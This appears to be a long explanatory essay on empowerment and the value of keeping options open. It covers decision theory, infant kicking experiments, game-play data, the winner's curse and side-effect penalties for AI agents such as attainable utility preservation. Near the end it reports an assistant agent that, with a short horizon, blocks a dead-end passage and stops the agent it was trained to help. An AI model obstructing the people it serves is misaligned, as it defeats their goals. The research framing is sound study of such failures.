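In *Static Choice in the Presence of Unforeseen Contingencies* (1992), Kreps reinterpreted the theory as a way to detect that people expect surprises. Suppose the only uncertainty the diner can foresee is whether the evening will be hot or cold. They could commit now to steak on a cold evening and salad on a hot one. If only the temperature mattered, this plan would be as good as choosing on the night. A diner who would pay to keep both meals available on a cold evening must think that something else could matter, even if they can't say what.

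The formula for such plans adds a second sum:

V(f) = Σₛ Σ_θ max over b in f(s) of U(b,θ,s).

Now s is a situation the diner can name, f(s) is the menu the plan allows in that situation, and θ stands for whatever else might affect the diner's taste. The ranking of plans determines how many values of θ the formula needs.

This works only for people who suspect that their list is incomplete. *A behavioral definition of unforeseen contingencies* (Kochov, 2018) makes the same assumption, and separates events that people haven't foreseen from events whose likelihood is unclear. The robot's world model doesn't include the possibility that its floor plan is incomplete, so it contains no reason to keep the freedom to choose later, and the robot would give up that freedom without getting anything in return.

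### Which tastes does the diner have in mind?

Kreps's formula has a weakness, which Dekel and colleagues illustrate with a diner who simply prefers longer menus to shorter ones. At least two quite different sets of tastes fit this ranking:

| | Set A: taste 1 | taste 2 | taste 3 | Set B: taste 1 | taste 2 | taste 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steak | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Fish | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
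| Salad | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

With set A, menus of one, two and three meals are worth 1, 2 and 3. With set B, they are worth 3, 5 and 6. Both sets rank longer menus higher, so the diner's ranking can't show which set is correct. Combining the two sets gives a third that also fits the ranking but has six tastes instead of three, so the number of tastes doesn't measure how uncertain the diner is.

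*Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) solved this by allowing lotteries on the menu. Suppose a menu offers steak, or a coin toss between fish and salad, and a coin toss between steak and fish is then added. With set A, the menu is worth 2 before and after, so the diner is indifferent to the addition. With set B, its value rises from 4.5 to 5, because the new lottery is the best choice for someone with the second taste. Whether the diner values the extra lottery therefore rules out at least one of the sets.

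They proved that only one set of tastes fits the ranking if, under each taste, a lottery is worth the average of what its results are worth. They call this set the subjective state space, and its size measures the diner's uncertainty about the future. This kind of representation mainly requires the diner to be indifferent to an offer to randomise among the items on a menu. In 2007, Dekel, Lipman and colleagues published a correction with stronger axioms for two of the paper's three representations.

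Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini also dropped Kreps's first axiom for most of their results. A dieter may prefer a menu without cake, and their theory can represent this preference by counting the satisfaction of some future tastes as a loss.

### What the ranking cannot supply

This theory doesn't give the robot a way to score the cupboard. It derives a set of tastes from a ranking of menus, but the robot has to produce that ranking from what it knows. The number of menus to rank also grows quickly. Three meals can form 7 menus, ten can form 1,023 and twenty can form more than a million, even without lotteries.

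Dekel and colleagues also say they are agnostic about whether the person foresees the derived tastes or only acts as if foreseeing them. In their 1998 survey, they suggest studying how an agent constructs its list of states and where its probabilities come from, which the theories they reviewed don't explain.

The ranking of menus also doesn't reveal how probable each taste is. According to *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* (Sadowski, 2009), representations of this kind can't separate a person's tastes from their beliefs, because doubling every number in one taste's row changes a menu's value just as doubling that taste's probability would. Sadowski solves this by observing how the ranking changes with outside information. *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* (Krishna and Sadowski) extends the theory to repeated choices, using equations that define the value of a decision in terms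 of the values of later ones. A value function could therefore store a preference for flexibility, but something else would have to supply that preference.

A person's ranking of menus may also be wrong. If a diner sees no point in having soup on the menu, the tastes derived from the ranking will not include a taste for soup, but the diner may arrive with a cold and want some. The subjective state space, like subjective empowerment, describes what the agent allows for, which may not include everything that can happen.

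### Ranking menus by their length

An agent that doesn't know its future tastes could ignore them and count its options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, examined what would justify this. They wanted to compare how much freedom different menus give, and they used three axioms:

1. All menus with a single option give the same freedom, since none of them offers a choice.
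2. Two different options give more freedom than either alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus does not change which of them gives more freedom.

Together, the axioms allow only one ranking, by the number of options. By the first axiom, the one-option menus "train" and "bicycle" tie. By the third, they still tie when a bus is added to both. Replacing one option at a time in this way shows that all two-option menus tie, and the same argument works for longer menus. The second axiom ranks two options above one, and adding another option to both menus shows that three rank above two, and so on.

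Empowerment ranks states in the same way when chance plays no role, so the axioms could be used to defend it as a measure of freedom. Objections to the axioms also apply to empowerment.

One objection is that the third axiom ignores how similar options are. A menu with only a blue car and a menu with only a train offer equal freedom. If a red car is added to each, the two menus still offer equal freedom under the third axiom, though most travellers would say that a car and a train offer more than two cars. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, proposed comparing the range that a menu's options cover as well as their number. Empowerment avoids the problem if the agent's sensor does not detect the colour of cars, but it counts any two results that the sensor does distinguish as fully different.

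The economist Amartya Sen made a more basic objection, that the freedom a menu gives depends on how the person values its items. If menus are ranked by length, a menu of three superb options ties with a menu of three dreadful ones, and adding a fourth dreadful option puts the dreadful menu ahead. Pattanaik and Xu themselves described simple counting as naive. Counting can still be defended as a measure of how much freedom a menu gives, separate from what that freedom is worth, but an agent choosing where to go needs to know what it is worth.

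### A hundred ways to be tortured

A reader of the exchange between Cannell and Byrnes gave an extreme version of Sen's objection. The reader would refuse to press a button that gave them 100 new ways to be tortured, any of which they could activate at will, but would be strongly tempted by one that offered 100 new pleasures. The reader concluded that empowerment without any sense of good and bad doesn't accurately describe the behaviour of people or animals.

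If a person already has 100 distinct outcomes to choose from, either button doubles the number and raises their empowerment by 1 bit. Under Kreps's formula, by contrast, a torture adds value to the menu only if some future taste would make it the best item, while a new pleasure might well be the best item under some future taste.

However, Kreps's formula implies indifference to the torture button, which the reader would refuse. Under the first axiom, a longer menu can't be worse. In real life it can, because people may press a button by accident or be forced to press it. Empowerment also leaves out this danger, because it assumes that the agent controls its own actions completely. An ordinary value function could include the danger by assigning a probability to an accidental press and a large loss to the result.

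The reader proposed to define empowerment as the ability to reach desired states, with the desires coming from innate drives. Such an agent wouldn't have to foresee its specific tasks, but it would have to know roughly which kinds of outcome are good or bad. Another fix is to count only the options a reasonable person might choose. Someone then has to decide which preferences are reasonable, which requires a list of preferences in place of the list of outcomes.

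### Random goals as stand-ins

Attainable utility preservation is a method for AI agents that uses such a list without claiming that it is correct. Alexander Turner, one of the researchers behind POWER, proposed it with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). They were concerned that a designer might give an agent the wrong reward function and discover the mistake only after the agent had done permanent damage. The agent therefore receives some auxiliary goals, which it never has to pursue, and a penalty for changing its ability to pursue them. A simple form of the new reward is

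R′(s,a) = R(s,a) − (λ/n) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)|.

R is the task reward, n is the number of auxiliary goals and λ is the weight of the penalty. Qᵢ(s,a) is the total reward the agent could get for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as it could. ∅ means doing nothing for one step.

Suppose the delivery robot is at the fork and has three auxiliary goals, to reach the kitchen, the workshop or the dock. Each would bring a reward of 10 on arrival, with a discount factor of 0.9. If λ is 1, the penalties are:

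| From the fork, the robot | Q for each goal | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| stays where it is | 8.1 | 0 |
| goes to the junction | 9.0 | 0.9 |
| enters the cupboard, which does not latch | 7.3 | 0.8 |
| enters the cupboard, which latches | 0 | 8.1 |

The robot will enter the latching cupboard only if its task offers a large reward for doing so. Going to the junction also has a small penalty, even though it brings all three goals closer, because the formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. The method therefore preserves the agent's options and does not seek more of them. The robot must still know about the latch, or its estimate of Q will be wrong.

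In small grid worlds, Turner and colleagues found that the method worked even with random auxiliary goals, which carried no information about what the designer wanted. In one of these worlds, a crate stands between the agent and its target, and a crate pushed into a corner can't be moved out. An agent with random auxiliary goals moved the crate in a way it could undo. A trapped crate puts many states out of reach, and some of them would probably have been valuable for a randomly chosen goal. POWER drops for the same reason when the cupboard latches behind the robot.

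Later in 2020, Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested the method in larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. According to *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, the agent needed only one random auxiliary goal to complete its task while avoiding many side effects, with a modest loss in performance. The goal depended on a compressed description of the scene that a neural network had learned beforehand, so it was not completely arbitrary.

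In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Victoria Krakovna and colleagues rewarded an agent for remaining able to do possible future tasks. They noticed that such an agent might interfere with other people, for example by stopping someone from eating food that a future task could involve. They therefore excluded tasks that would have become impossible if the agent had followed a default course of action, such as doing nothing.

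### What the stand-ins assume

In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), Turner, Aseem Saxena and Tadepalli identified a situation in which this kind of trade-off is correct. An agent begins with an imperfect goal and learns the true one later. Its best policy balances reward for the first goal against its ability to pursue the range of goals it might receive. The stand-ins then represent a guess at the probabilities of future goals, which is the same kind of list that a value function would need.

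Choosing the goals at random doesn't make the guess neutral. If every outcome gets a random reward between 0 and 1, a torture is as likely to score well as a pleasure. Going from 100 outcomes to 200 raises the expected reward of the best one from 0.990 to 0.995, whichever of the two buttons adds the extra outcomes. An agent using these random rewards would protect both sets of options equally.

Goals are also limited to things in the agent's description of the world. If the robot's state records its position but not the condition of the floor, scratching the floor changes none of its auxiliary values and so carries no penalty, however many random goals it has. Adding the floor's condition to the state would fix this, but someone has to know to include it.

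Even so, stand-ins can protect options that nobody listed. Suppose the robot's only auxiliary goal is to reach the kitchen. To keep the kitchen reachable, it must stay out of the latching cupboard, which also keeps the workshop and the dock within reach. If someone later thinks of an errand in the workshop, the robot can do it, because the routes to the kitchen and the workshop both go through the junction. But if the robot locked the cupboard from the outside and lost the key, the penalty would be zero, because the kitchen would be as easy to reach as before. The robot could then never collect a parcel left inside the cupboard.

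## Do animals and people act on an estimate of their open options?

A designer can give a robot stand-in goals that keep useful options open, even though the robot has no model of what those options are for. Evolution may have done something similar for young animals. A kitten that enjoys pouncing will probably hunt better as an adult, whether or not its brain connects the two. Byrnes explains much early behaviour this way, by separate innate drives for grasping, standing, play-fighting and so on. Cannell thinks a general drive for control and information produces most of it.

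### Why does a young bat flap?

According to Byrnes, newborn bats flap their wings constantly although they are too young and weak to fly, while human newborns never flap their arms. Flapping is useless to both at that age and will later help only the bat, which can't know this. As with the lock pick, whether the practice is empowering depends on the situations the animal will meet later. Byrnes concludes that no general calculation could lead a bat to practise flapping and a human baby to practise grasping, so each must want to practise its own movement from the start.

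Cannell replies that the newborn estimates what it can control now, such as its limbs, head and the sounds it makes, so it has nothing to work out. A drive for control makes a bat flap because its long arms are built for flapping, and makes a human baby flail because its arms are short and stubby.

If a young bat can move its wings into four positions that feel different, it has 2 bits of control over what it feels, even before it flies or knows that it ever will. Flapping therefore has some value by this measure, though Byrnes assumes it has none. But four slow stretches would also give 2 bits, so the score doesn't explain why the bat flaps. A drive for information doesn't explain it either, because that drive should fade once the bat has learned what its wings do. Byrnes allows that curiosity could produce an occasional flap but thinks bats practise far too much for curiosity to explain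 it.

Cannell's better answer is that an animal estimates its options by sampling movements it is already likely to make. If bats are born inclined to flap, their estimates start from flapping, and the general drive then improves the flapping. This would explain the difference between bats and babies, but it accepts an innate inclination specific to bats, which is much of what Byrnes wanted to show.

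Byrnes assumed that bats raised away from other bats also practise flapping, but said he hadn't checked. Confirming this would rule out imitation, but it wouldn't show whether bats flap because they seek control or only because they have an urge to flap, since neither explanation needs imitation. A better test would change what the animal's movements do, for example by letting a young bat switch a sound on and off by moving its feet. A bat that seeks control should start to move its feet more, while one with only an urge to flap should carry on as before.

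### Why start a fight?

Byrnes thinks the main purpose of play-fighting is to train young animals for real fights, but they do it even if they have never seen a real fight. Once a play-fight has started, a young animal has obvious reasons to avoid being pinned, but those reasons don't explain why the fight started when the animal could have lain down beside its sibling instead.

Cannell's cat learned from losing to the dog which situations to avoid, and the dog gains control by holding the cat down. A general drive to keep options open explains both behaviors, but it has more trouble explaining why the cat takes part at all, since the cat could keep its options open by staying on the table. Cannell can answer that an unpredictable opponent provides information. But a theory with drives for both options and information can explain an animal that takes a risk as well as one that avoids it,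 so it makes few predictions unless it specifies how much weight each drive has. Cannell suggests that genes influence these weights and that they change as the animal grows up, but gives no values.

Cannell accepts that some of the skill is instinctive, and he says the animals' restraint needs a more specific explanation, since the cat doesn't fully extend its claws and neither animal bites with full force. Byrnes adds that each species has its own play signals, such as the dog's "play bow". A general drive could lead a dog to learn a signal that works, but it doesn't explain why dogs everywhere use the same one.

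### Would a general drive be enough?

Cannell points out that artificial agents that maximise their options have learned many motor skills, including walking on two legs. Byrnes accepts this but doubts that evolution would have relied only on a general drive to maximise options. He imagines two learning systems in identical bodies, one with only this drive and the other with the same drive plus innate rewards for a few skills that suit that body, such as standing. He expects the second to learn the same things faster and more reliably, particularly early on. Because evolution strongly favours learning motor control quickly, he expects to find such rewards in the brain.

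The argument is plausible, although extra rewards don't always help much. In the test on a simulated humanoid robot, potential-based shaping sped up learning only slightly. Newborn reflexes support Byrnes more directly. Babies make stepping movements long before their muscles and brains are ready for walking, so at least part of that skill is innate and specific.

Cannell answers that the brainstem, the part of the brain just above the spinal cord, has no room for a separate reward for everything a person can learn. But Byrnes's explanation needs only a limited number of these rewards, and he agrees that people must learn skills such as ballet and touch-typing in a more general way. Cannell also says that humans take longer to learn to walk than a rat's whole life, which would suggest that they get little innate help with it. That comparison is wrong, since most children walk at around one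 year and laboratory rats commonly live for two or three.

Rats can still move about in typical ways, and even play, without a cerebral cortex, the outer part of the brain. Byrnes concludes that lower parts of the brain produce these behaviours. Cannell replies that animals with smaller brains depend less on the cortex and that humans depend on it most. If that is right, both the rats and Cannell's own example of a cat are weak evidence about human babies.

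Part of this disagreement may be about names. Cannell allows for innate knowledge in the value function, while Byrnes prefers innate rewards. Wiewiora proved that potential-based shaping rewards produce the same learning as a suitable set of starting values. If the innate rewards have that form, nobody could tell the two accounts apart by watching an animal learn. The accounts differ if the reward lasts, because an animal rewarded for flapping would then keep flapping even after learning that it achieved nothing.

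### A ribbon from a foot to a mobile

Spontaneous movements begin at about 7.5 weeks of gestational age and continue into early infancy, as Fujihira and Taga (2023) note in *Dynamical systems model of development of the action differentiation in early infancy*. An infant could learn from these movements what its body does. To test whether infants learn this way, researchers commonly connect one of an infant's feet to an overhead mobile, so that a kick moves the mobile, and measure whether the infant kicks more.

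Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023), in *Meaning from movement and stillness*, tracked the feet of 16 infants aged three to four months. A mobile hung still at first, and then an experimenter set it moving from time to time. Next, they attached ribbons to one foot for up to six minutes, and a motor turned the mobile faster when the infant kicked harder. Finally, they detached the ribbons and the mobile stayed still.

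| Period | Movement of the foot (metres per minute) |
|---|---|
| Experimenter moves the mobile | 6.07 |
| First minute with the ribbons | 6.42 |
| Most active minute with the ribbons | 10.12 |
| After the ribbons come off | 10.30 |

Infants' movement fell by 34% when the experimenter moved the mobile, though they should have kicked more if they simply found a moving mobile exciting. They also kept moving at a high rate after the mobile stopped responding, which Sloan and colleagues interpret as an attempt to restore the connection.

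The increase is smaller when measured against the opening period. If the 34% applies to the group's average, the infants were moving at about 9.2 metres per minute before the mobile moved. The two high figures are only about a tenth above that, so much of the rise may be a recovery from freezing at an unfamiliar sight. The most active minute was also selected from up to six, and the highest would look high even if movement varied at random. All the infants went through the periods in the same order, so they may also have moved more because they grew restless as the session went on.

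With the ribbons on, the infants typically moved for about 3.2 seconds and then stopped for about 2.3. Sloan and colleagues argue that stopping is informative, because an infant that never stopped could not rule out that something else was driving the mobile. The formula for mutual information gives the same result. If the mobile moves exactly when the foot does, the mutual information between them is 0 bits when the infant kicks constantly and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the infant kicks half the time. The typical durations correspond to moving 58% of the time, or 0.98 bits.

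Infants froze whenever the mobile moved and started kicking again when it stopped. This reaction produces the same rhythm without any estimate, so it is a simpler explanation, though the rhythm could also be a sign that infants make full use of their control. About a minute and a half into this period, one boy also began kicking almost continuously. This lowers the mutual information but keeps the mobile turning, so he may have kicked because he liked to watch it move.

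### What extra kicks can and cannot show

Infants can kick more without having any idea of control. *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption* notes that an artificial agent can produce the same rise in kicking with no model of what its actions cause. It also notes that researchers still disagree about how to measure a sense of agency in infants.

Xu and Triesch (2026), in *Infants and Mobiles*, built such an agent and compared it with other agents in simulations. Each of its four limbs starts with a 20% chance of moving. If the mobile moves after a limb does, the chance for that limb goes up by 1%, and otherwise it goes down by 0.5%. This rule was enough to make the agent move the limb connected to the mobile more often.

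Their own model instead estimates what each limb causes. It compares how the mobile moves after a limb has moved with how the mobile moves overall. The more the two distributions differ, the more likely the limb is to move again. Both models predict more kicking in the ordinary experiment. But if the mobile turns by itself and a kick makes it stop, the model that learns from the mobile's motion predicts less movement of the connected limb, while the causal model predicts more.

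An agent that seeks empowerment should also kick more in this reversed version, because stopping the mobile gives as much control as starting it (1 bit). The experiment would therefore show whether infants kick because they like seeing the mobile move or because they like having an effect, but it would not distinguish empowerment from Xu and Triesch's causal model. Xu and Triesch have run the experiment only in simulation and suggest trying it with infants.

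They also tested a "controllability" model, which favours limbs whose movement makes the mobile more predictable. It failed when a limb sent the mobile unpredictably to either side. This failure shouldn't count against empowerment. If the mobile swings left or right at random after a kick and otherwise hangs still, an observer who sees it swing knows the infant kicked. If the infant kicks half the time, the mutual information between the kick and the mobile's movement is 1 bit, even though nobody can predict which way the mobile will go.

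Infants' behavior after the researchers disconnect the mobile is stronger evidence that they form expectations. They often kick even more for a while before they give up, which is called an extinction burst. An agent that learns only from reward should kick less and less. Xu and Triesch's model produces the burst once they add a term for surprise, but they chose the weight of that term to fit data from infants, so the good fit is not an independent test. They also describe a study of infants aged three to four and a half months, in which only those whose brain signals registered the missing effect showed a pronounced burst.

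An infant that expects its kick to move the mobile has learned something about the effect of one action. It would need this knowledge to estimate its options, but having it doesn't mean the infant makes such an estimate. In these experiments the infant can use the control it has, but it can't choose between a situation with more control and one with less, so the results don't show whether infants seek open options. To test that, researchers would have to offer a choice, for example between two mobiles that move equally often, only one of which responds to the infant in several distinguishable ways.

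Bednarski, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infants in Control* that earlier work concentrated on how infants respond to the effects of their movements and neglected whether they control the movements. They hid pictures under a plain surface that 45 infants aged six to ten months could "scratch" away by looking at it, and they present the experiment as evidence of agency. However, an infant may steer its eyes skilfully because it wants to see the picture, rather than because it values being able to steer.

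### Infants with little chance to practise

If control comes from practice, infants who can hardly move should be slow to learn it. In Tajikistan, many infants spend 18 to 22 hours a day at three months of age in a gahvora, a cradle that binds their limbs and body. Karasik, Robinson and Dodojonova (2026), in *Effects of Gahvora Cradling on Learning, Motor Behavior, and Expression of Affect*, tested 26 of these infants at home with a mobile. They counted kicks for three minutes before connecting the mobile, for nine minutes while one leg controlled it, and for three minutes after disconnecting it.

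As a group, the infants came to kick more with the connected leg than with the free one, a difference that was absent at the start. This is better evidence of learning than a general rise in kicking, which might only mean that the infants were warming up after leaving the cradle. Infants who had just left the cradle kicked less at first than those who had been out longer, but the two groups' increases relative to their own starting rates did not differ significantly. When the researchers disconnected the mobile, kicking stayed above its starting level and the infants fussed much more.

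Karasik and colleagues write that all the infants learned, but only 14 of the 26 met the usual criterion of kicking at least 1.5 times as often at the end of training as at the start. In North American samples, 80 to 90% of infants this age show learning in one session. The average ratio in Tajikistan was 3.9, but individual ratios ranged from 0 to 25, so a few infants account for much of the average. The study also had no comparison group of infants whose kicks had no effect on the mobile. They acknowledge that they would need one to rule out tiredness or the passing of time as an explanation for the fussing.

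Even with these weaknesses, the experiment suggests that infants don't need months of free kicking to discover what a leg can do. This is consistent with Cannell's general learning mechanism if that mechanism works quickly. Earlier research by the same group found small, temporary differences in these children, who still sit and walk within international norms. Byrnes could explain this by innate drives and reflexes that need little practice, and Cannell by a few well-used hours outside the cradle each day.

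### Doors, keys and slot machines

Adults can answer questions and choose between situations, so experimenters can separate control from its usual benefits. In *Keeping Doors Open* (2004), Jiwoong Shin and Dan Ariely had people play a computer game in which they earned money in rooms behind several doors. In some versions, a door eventually disappeared if a player neglected it. Players spent effort and money to keep these doors available, even when the rooms behind them seemed of little interest. They still tended to do this when they had experience with the game or information about the payoffs.

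Shin and Ariely's last experiment suggested that the players gave up reward to keep doors open because they disliked losing a door, not because they wanted to stay flexible. Someone can follow the rule "save whatever is about to disappear" without estimating what it leads to, so their choices are better evidence for a rule of thumb than for an options score.

In *The Inherent Reward of Choice* (2011), Lauren Leotti and Mauricio Delgado measured how people react to the prospect of choosing. A signal indicated whether participants would pick one of two keys themselves or have to accept the computer's pick. Participants preferred the signal for choice, and it produced more activity in brain regions involved in processing rewards, although choosing did not bring larger rewards on average.

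If both keys have the same chances of each reward, the choice between them provides 0 bits of information about the reward, so actual control can't explain the preference. The participants may have believed that their choice mattered, in which case their subjective empowerment was above zero. Or they may have learned over a lifetime that choosing usually leads to better outcomes, and acted out of habit in the experiment. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

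Prachi Mistry and Mimi Liljeholm came closer to measuring a preference for control itself in *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control* (2016). Instrumental divergence is how much an agent's actions differ in their likely results. It equals the mutual information between actions and results when the agent uses each action equally often. Suppose one room has two slot machines that each give red and blue tokens equally often. In another room, one machine gives red nine times in ten and the other gives blue nine times in ten. A player who uses both machines equally often will get the same mixture of tokens in either room, but the choice of machine carries 0 bits of information about the token in the first room and 0.53 bits in the second.

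Mistry and Liljeholm found that people preferred situations with higher divergence when the expected payoff and the variety of results were the same. In another experiment, they compared choosing for oneself with having a computer choose, to check that people weren't simply attracted to varied results. Of these three studies, theirs is the best evidence that people respond to an estimate of control. But it covers only a few actions and one step. People may also do this by noticing that two machines behave differently, which is much easier than scoring every situation a planner can reach.

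### Exploring by what could come next

*Little Alchemy 2* is an online game that requires people to look further ahead. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time to make new ones. Fire and water make steam, for example. There are 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work.

In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) studied 29,493 players who made about 4.7 million attempts to combine elements. They rated each element by how many different elements it can produce when combined with any other. "Human" can produce 83 and "alien" only one. They call this count empowerment, but it is not a channel capacity, and it includes combinations with elements the player may not have yet.

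Players were more likely to use a new element immediately if it could produce many others. They were also more likely to keep playing after finding productive elements, but recent successes in themselves made them slightly more likely to stop.

The players didn't know the true counts, so Brändle and colleagues had to estimate what people would expect. They trained neural networks on part of the game, using numerical descriptions of how the elements' names occur in ordinary English, and had them predict the remaining combinations. The resulting scores approximate the players' subjective empowerment, but they are not independent of the real game and correlated at 0.83 with the true counts.

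They then used the scores to predict which combination a player chose over a random alternative. A positive weight means players favoured combinations with a high score. Empowerment had a weight of 0.38, and a preference for elements the player had used less often had a weight of 0.22. In a separate model, the tendency to reuse recent elements had a much larger weight, 1.76, partly because elements stay on the screen after a failed attempt. Empowerment still had an effect when the analysis included this tendency.

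A player who only wants combinations to work will also appear to seek empowerment, because a combination that fails produces nothing. Brändle and colleagues therefore compared successful choices only with successful alternatives, and failures with failures. The weight of the true counts was then 0.08. When they instead included the predicted chance of success as a separate factor, the weight of empowerment was 0.12. The effect remains in both checks but is considerably smaller than the first figure.

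Brändle and colleagues also built two smaller versions of the game with identical rules. *Tiny Alchemy* kept the ordinary names and pictures, while *Tiny Pixels* used invented names and scrambled pictures.

| | *Tiny Alchemy* | *Tiny Pixels* |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 97 | 98 |
| Average number of attempts | 466 | 159 |
| Average number of elements found | 89 | 28 |
| Weight of empowerment | 0.30 | −0.05 |
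| Weight of little-used elements | 0.09 | 0.09 |

A fixed habit, such as always trying the newest element, would have worked with or without the names and pictures. The effect of empowerment disappeared without them, so it must depend on what players know about things like clay and life. This is good evidence that adults predict what an element could lead to and act on that prediction.

This is weaker evidence of a drive for open options. Players of the two smaller versions earned 10 cents for each new element, so a productive element could earn them more money later. Players of the original game weren't paid, but many presumably wanted to find as many elements as they could. For players with that aim, an ordinary value function would also score "human" above "alien". Brändle and colleagues mention that players might instead set themselves goals such as making chicken soup, and that other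 strategies might also fit the data. An experiment could separate these explanations by rewarding people for making one particular element and checking whether they still make productive elements that don't help them reach it.

The players of *Tiny Pixels* were somewhat like Byrnes's newborn, since they could combine things but didn't know what the results would be good for. They still favoured elements they had used less, but showed no preference for elements that would open up more of the game. This fits Cannell's claim that an agent's estimate of its empowerment depends on what it knows. It also supports Byrnes's objection, because an agent that knows almost nothing about its world has no useful estimate to act on, however strongly it is built to seek control.

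## What happens when a planner maximises a mistaken estimate?

The players of *Tiny Pixels* could ignore where an element would lead, but a planner that maximises a score has to compare its estimates and act on the highest, however poor they are.

Suppose ten states each offer 2 bits of empowerment, and the planner's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages 2.77 bits, because the state that looks best is usually the one the planner overestimates most. With 100 such states, the highest estimate averages 3.25 bits, so a planner that compares more states overestimates the one it chooses by more, on average.

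Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler with introducing the closely related "optimizer's curse" in 2006. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) traces the bias to Jensen's inequality, which here implies that the average of the highest estimate can't be lower than the highest average estimate.

These errors can add up in a value function. If the planner plans to choose among ten such states at every step, with a discount factor of 0.9, the true total is 20 bits but the stored value will be about 27.7 bits.

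### What data and caution change

When all ten states are equally good, the planner gets less than it estimated but loses nothing by its choice. If an eleventh state offers 2.3 bits and the planner estimates it exactly, the planner will still choose one of the ten worse states 96% of the time, because its estimate for that state is too high.

More data reduces the noise. The standard deviation halves with four times as many independent observations and falls to a quarter with sixteen times as many.

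A planner can also correct for noise by moving each estimate towards the average. *SAGE* (2026), which describes a method for improving the instructions given to language models, uses a standard formula for this:

corrected estimate = μ + b(y − μ), with b = τ² / (τ² + s²).

Here y is the raw estimate, μ is the average true score of such states, τ is how much true scores typically vary, and s is the noise. If μ is 2, τ is 0.25 and s is 0.5, then b is 0.2, and an estimate of 2.77 shrinks to 2.15. A precisely known score does not change. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the correction gives a more realistic score for the top state but leaves the ranking unchanged.

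A cruder form of caution subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, such as two standard deviations, from the estimate. The table compares these methods in two situations. In the first, the planner chooses between the known state and the ten worse ones. In the second, the only alternative to the known state is an unfamiliar room that truly offers 3 bits.

| Method | Wrongly prefers one of the ten | Correctly prefers the 3-bit room |
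|---|---|---|
| Raw estimates | 96% | 92% |
| Four times the data | 71% | over 99% |
| Sixteen times the data | 8% | over 99% |
| Shrinking towards the average | 1% | 16% |
| Penalty of two standard deviations | 5% | 27% |

Only data improves both columns. Caution prevents bad choices, but it also keeps the planner out of the good room, where it would have collected data showing that the room is good. Shrinking does worst in the good room, whose score is far from 2 bits, because it assumes that such scores are rare. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn that methods like this are sensitive to their prior assumptions, perhaps especially when someone has selected the winner first.

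Jung and colleagues raised the scores of unfamiliar states instead of penalising them. This makes sense if the agent can leave a state that turns out to be disappointing, but a penalty is safer if the agent might get trapped there.

### Echoes and mirrors

More data doesn't help if the score measures the wrong thing. Cannell gives two examples in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. An agent that acts by typing could use an echo command, which repeats on the screen whatever the agent types. An agent with a body could stand in front of a mirror. Either agent would gain a lot of control over what it senses but very little over anything else.

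If the agent can type any ten letters and the screen repeats them, its empowerment is log₂ 26¹⁰, or 47 bits. Another command might open or close any of eight water valves without displaying a result. This gives the agent 8 bits of control over a building's water supply, but that control scores zero because the agent's sensor doesn't register the valves' positions.

Cannell's remedy is to measure the agent's effect on the state of the world instead of on its sensations. This works well for the mirror. Suppose a robot can hold its arm in 16 positions but its camera can see the arm only in a mirror. If the score measures the effect of the robot's actions on camera images, it is 0 bits without the mirror and 4 bits with it. If the score measures their effect on states, it is 4 bits either way, because the arm's position is part of the state whether or not the robot sees it. The robot therefore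 has no reason to seek out mirrors.

The echo is harder to deal with. The valves now contribute their 8 bits, but the text on the screen still contributes 47, because the screen is also part of the world. Cannell points out that immediate sensations affect only a subset of the states in a world model. That reduces the problem if the agent has plenty to control in the rest of the model. Otherwise, somebody has to decide to give control of the text less weight than control of the water.

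Scoring states also requires a better world model, because the agent must work out what the valves are doing without seeing them. If the agent scores sensations instead, it can check its predictions against what it later senses.

Cannell notes that the simple definition also mistakenly treats the agent as something outside the world that can always send any action into it. But someone can cut the wire that carries its actions. An agent whose model omits the wire will predict the same number of options after the cut, so it has no reason to protect the wire.

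### An assistant that blocks the way

Even a well-defined score can mislead if it doesn't look far enough ahead. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, found an example when they trained an assistant to help another agent, the leader, without telling it the leader's goal. The assistant's reward was the leader's "choice", which they measured in three ways:

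- discrete choice, the number of states the leader can reach in n steps
- entropic choice, the entropy of the leader's state after n steps
- immediate choice, the entropy of the leader's next action.

Unlike empowerment, these measures depend on how the leader behaves, and they may count variety that the leader doesn't control. But the assistant can estimate them by watching the leader, whereas estimating empowerment requires knowing which actions the leader has and what each would do.

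In the first tests, both agents moved on a small grid. The leader had already learned to go to an apple, and Franzmeyer and colleagues then fixed its behaviour. The assistant learned to maximise the discounted sum of the leader's future choice. The researchers tried horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps with discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7. They ran each combination ten times, and the outcome was always the same.

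In one layout, a door between the leader and the apple stayed open only while the assistant stood on a switch. Assistants with longer horizons and the higher discount factor held the door open. Those with short horizons and the lower discount factor did nothing useful.

In another layout, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a dead-end passage. With the higher discount factor, the assistant kept out of the way when the horizon was long, but when the horizon was short it stood at the entrance to the passage and never let the leader in.

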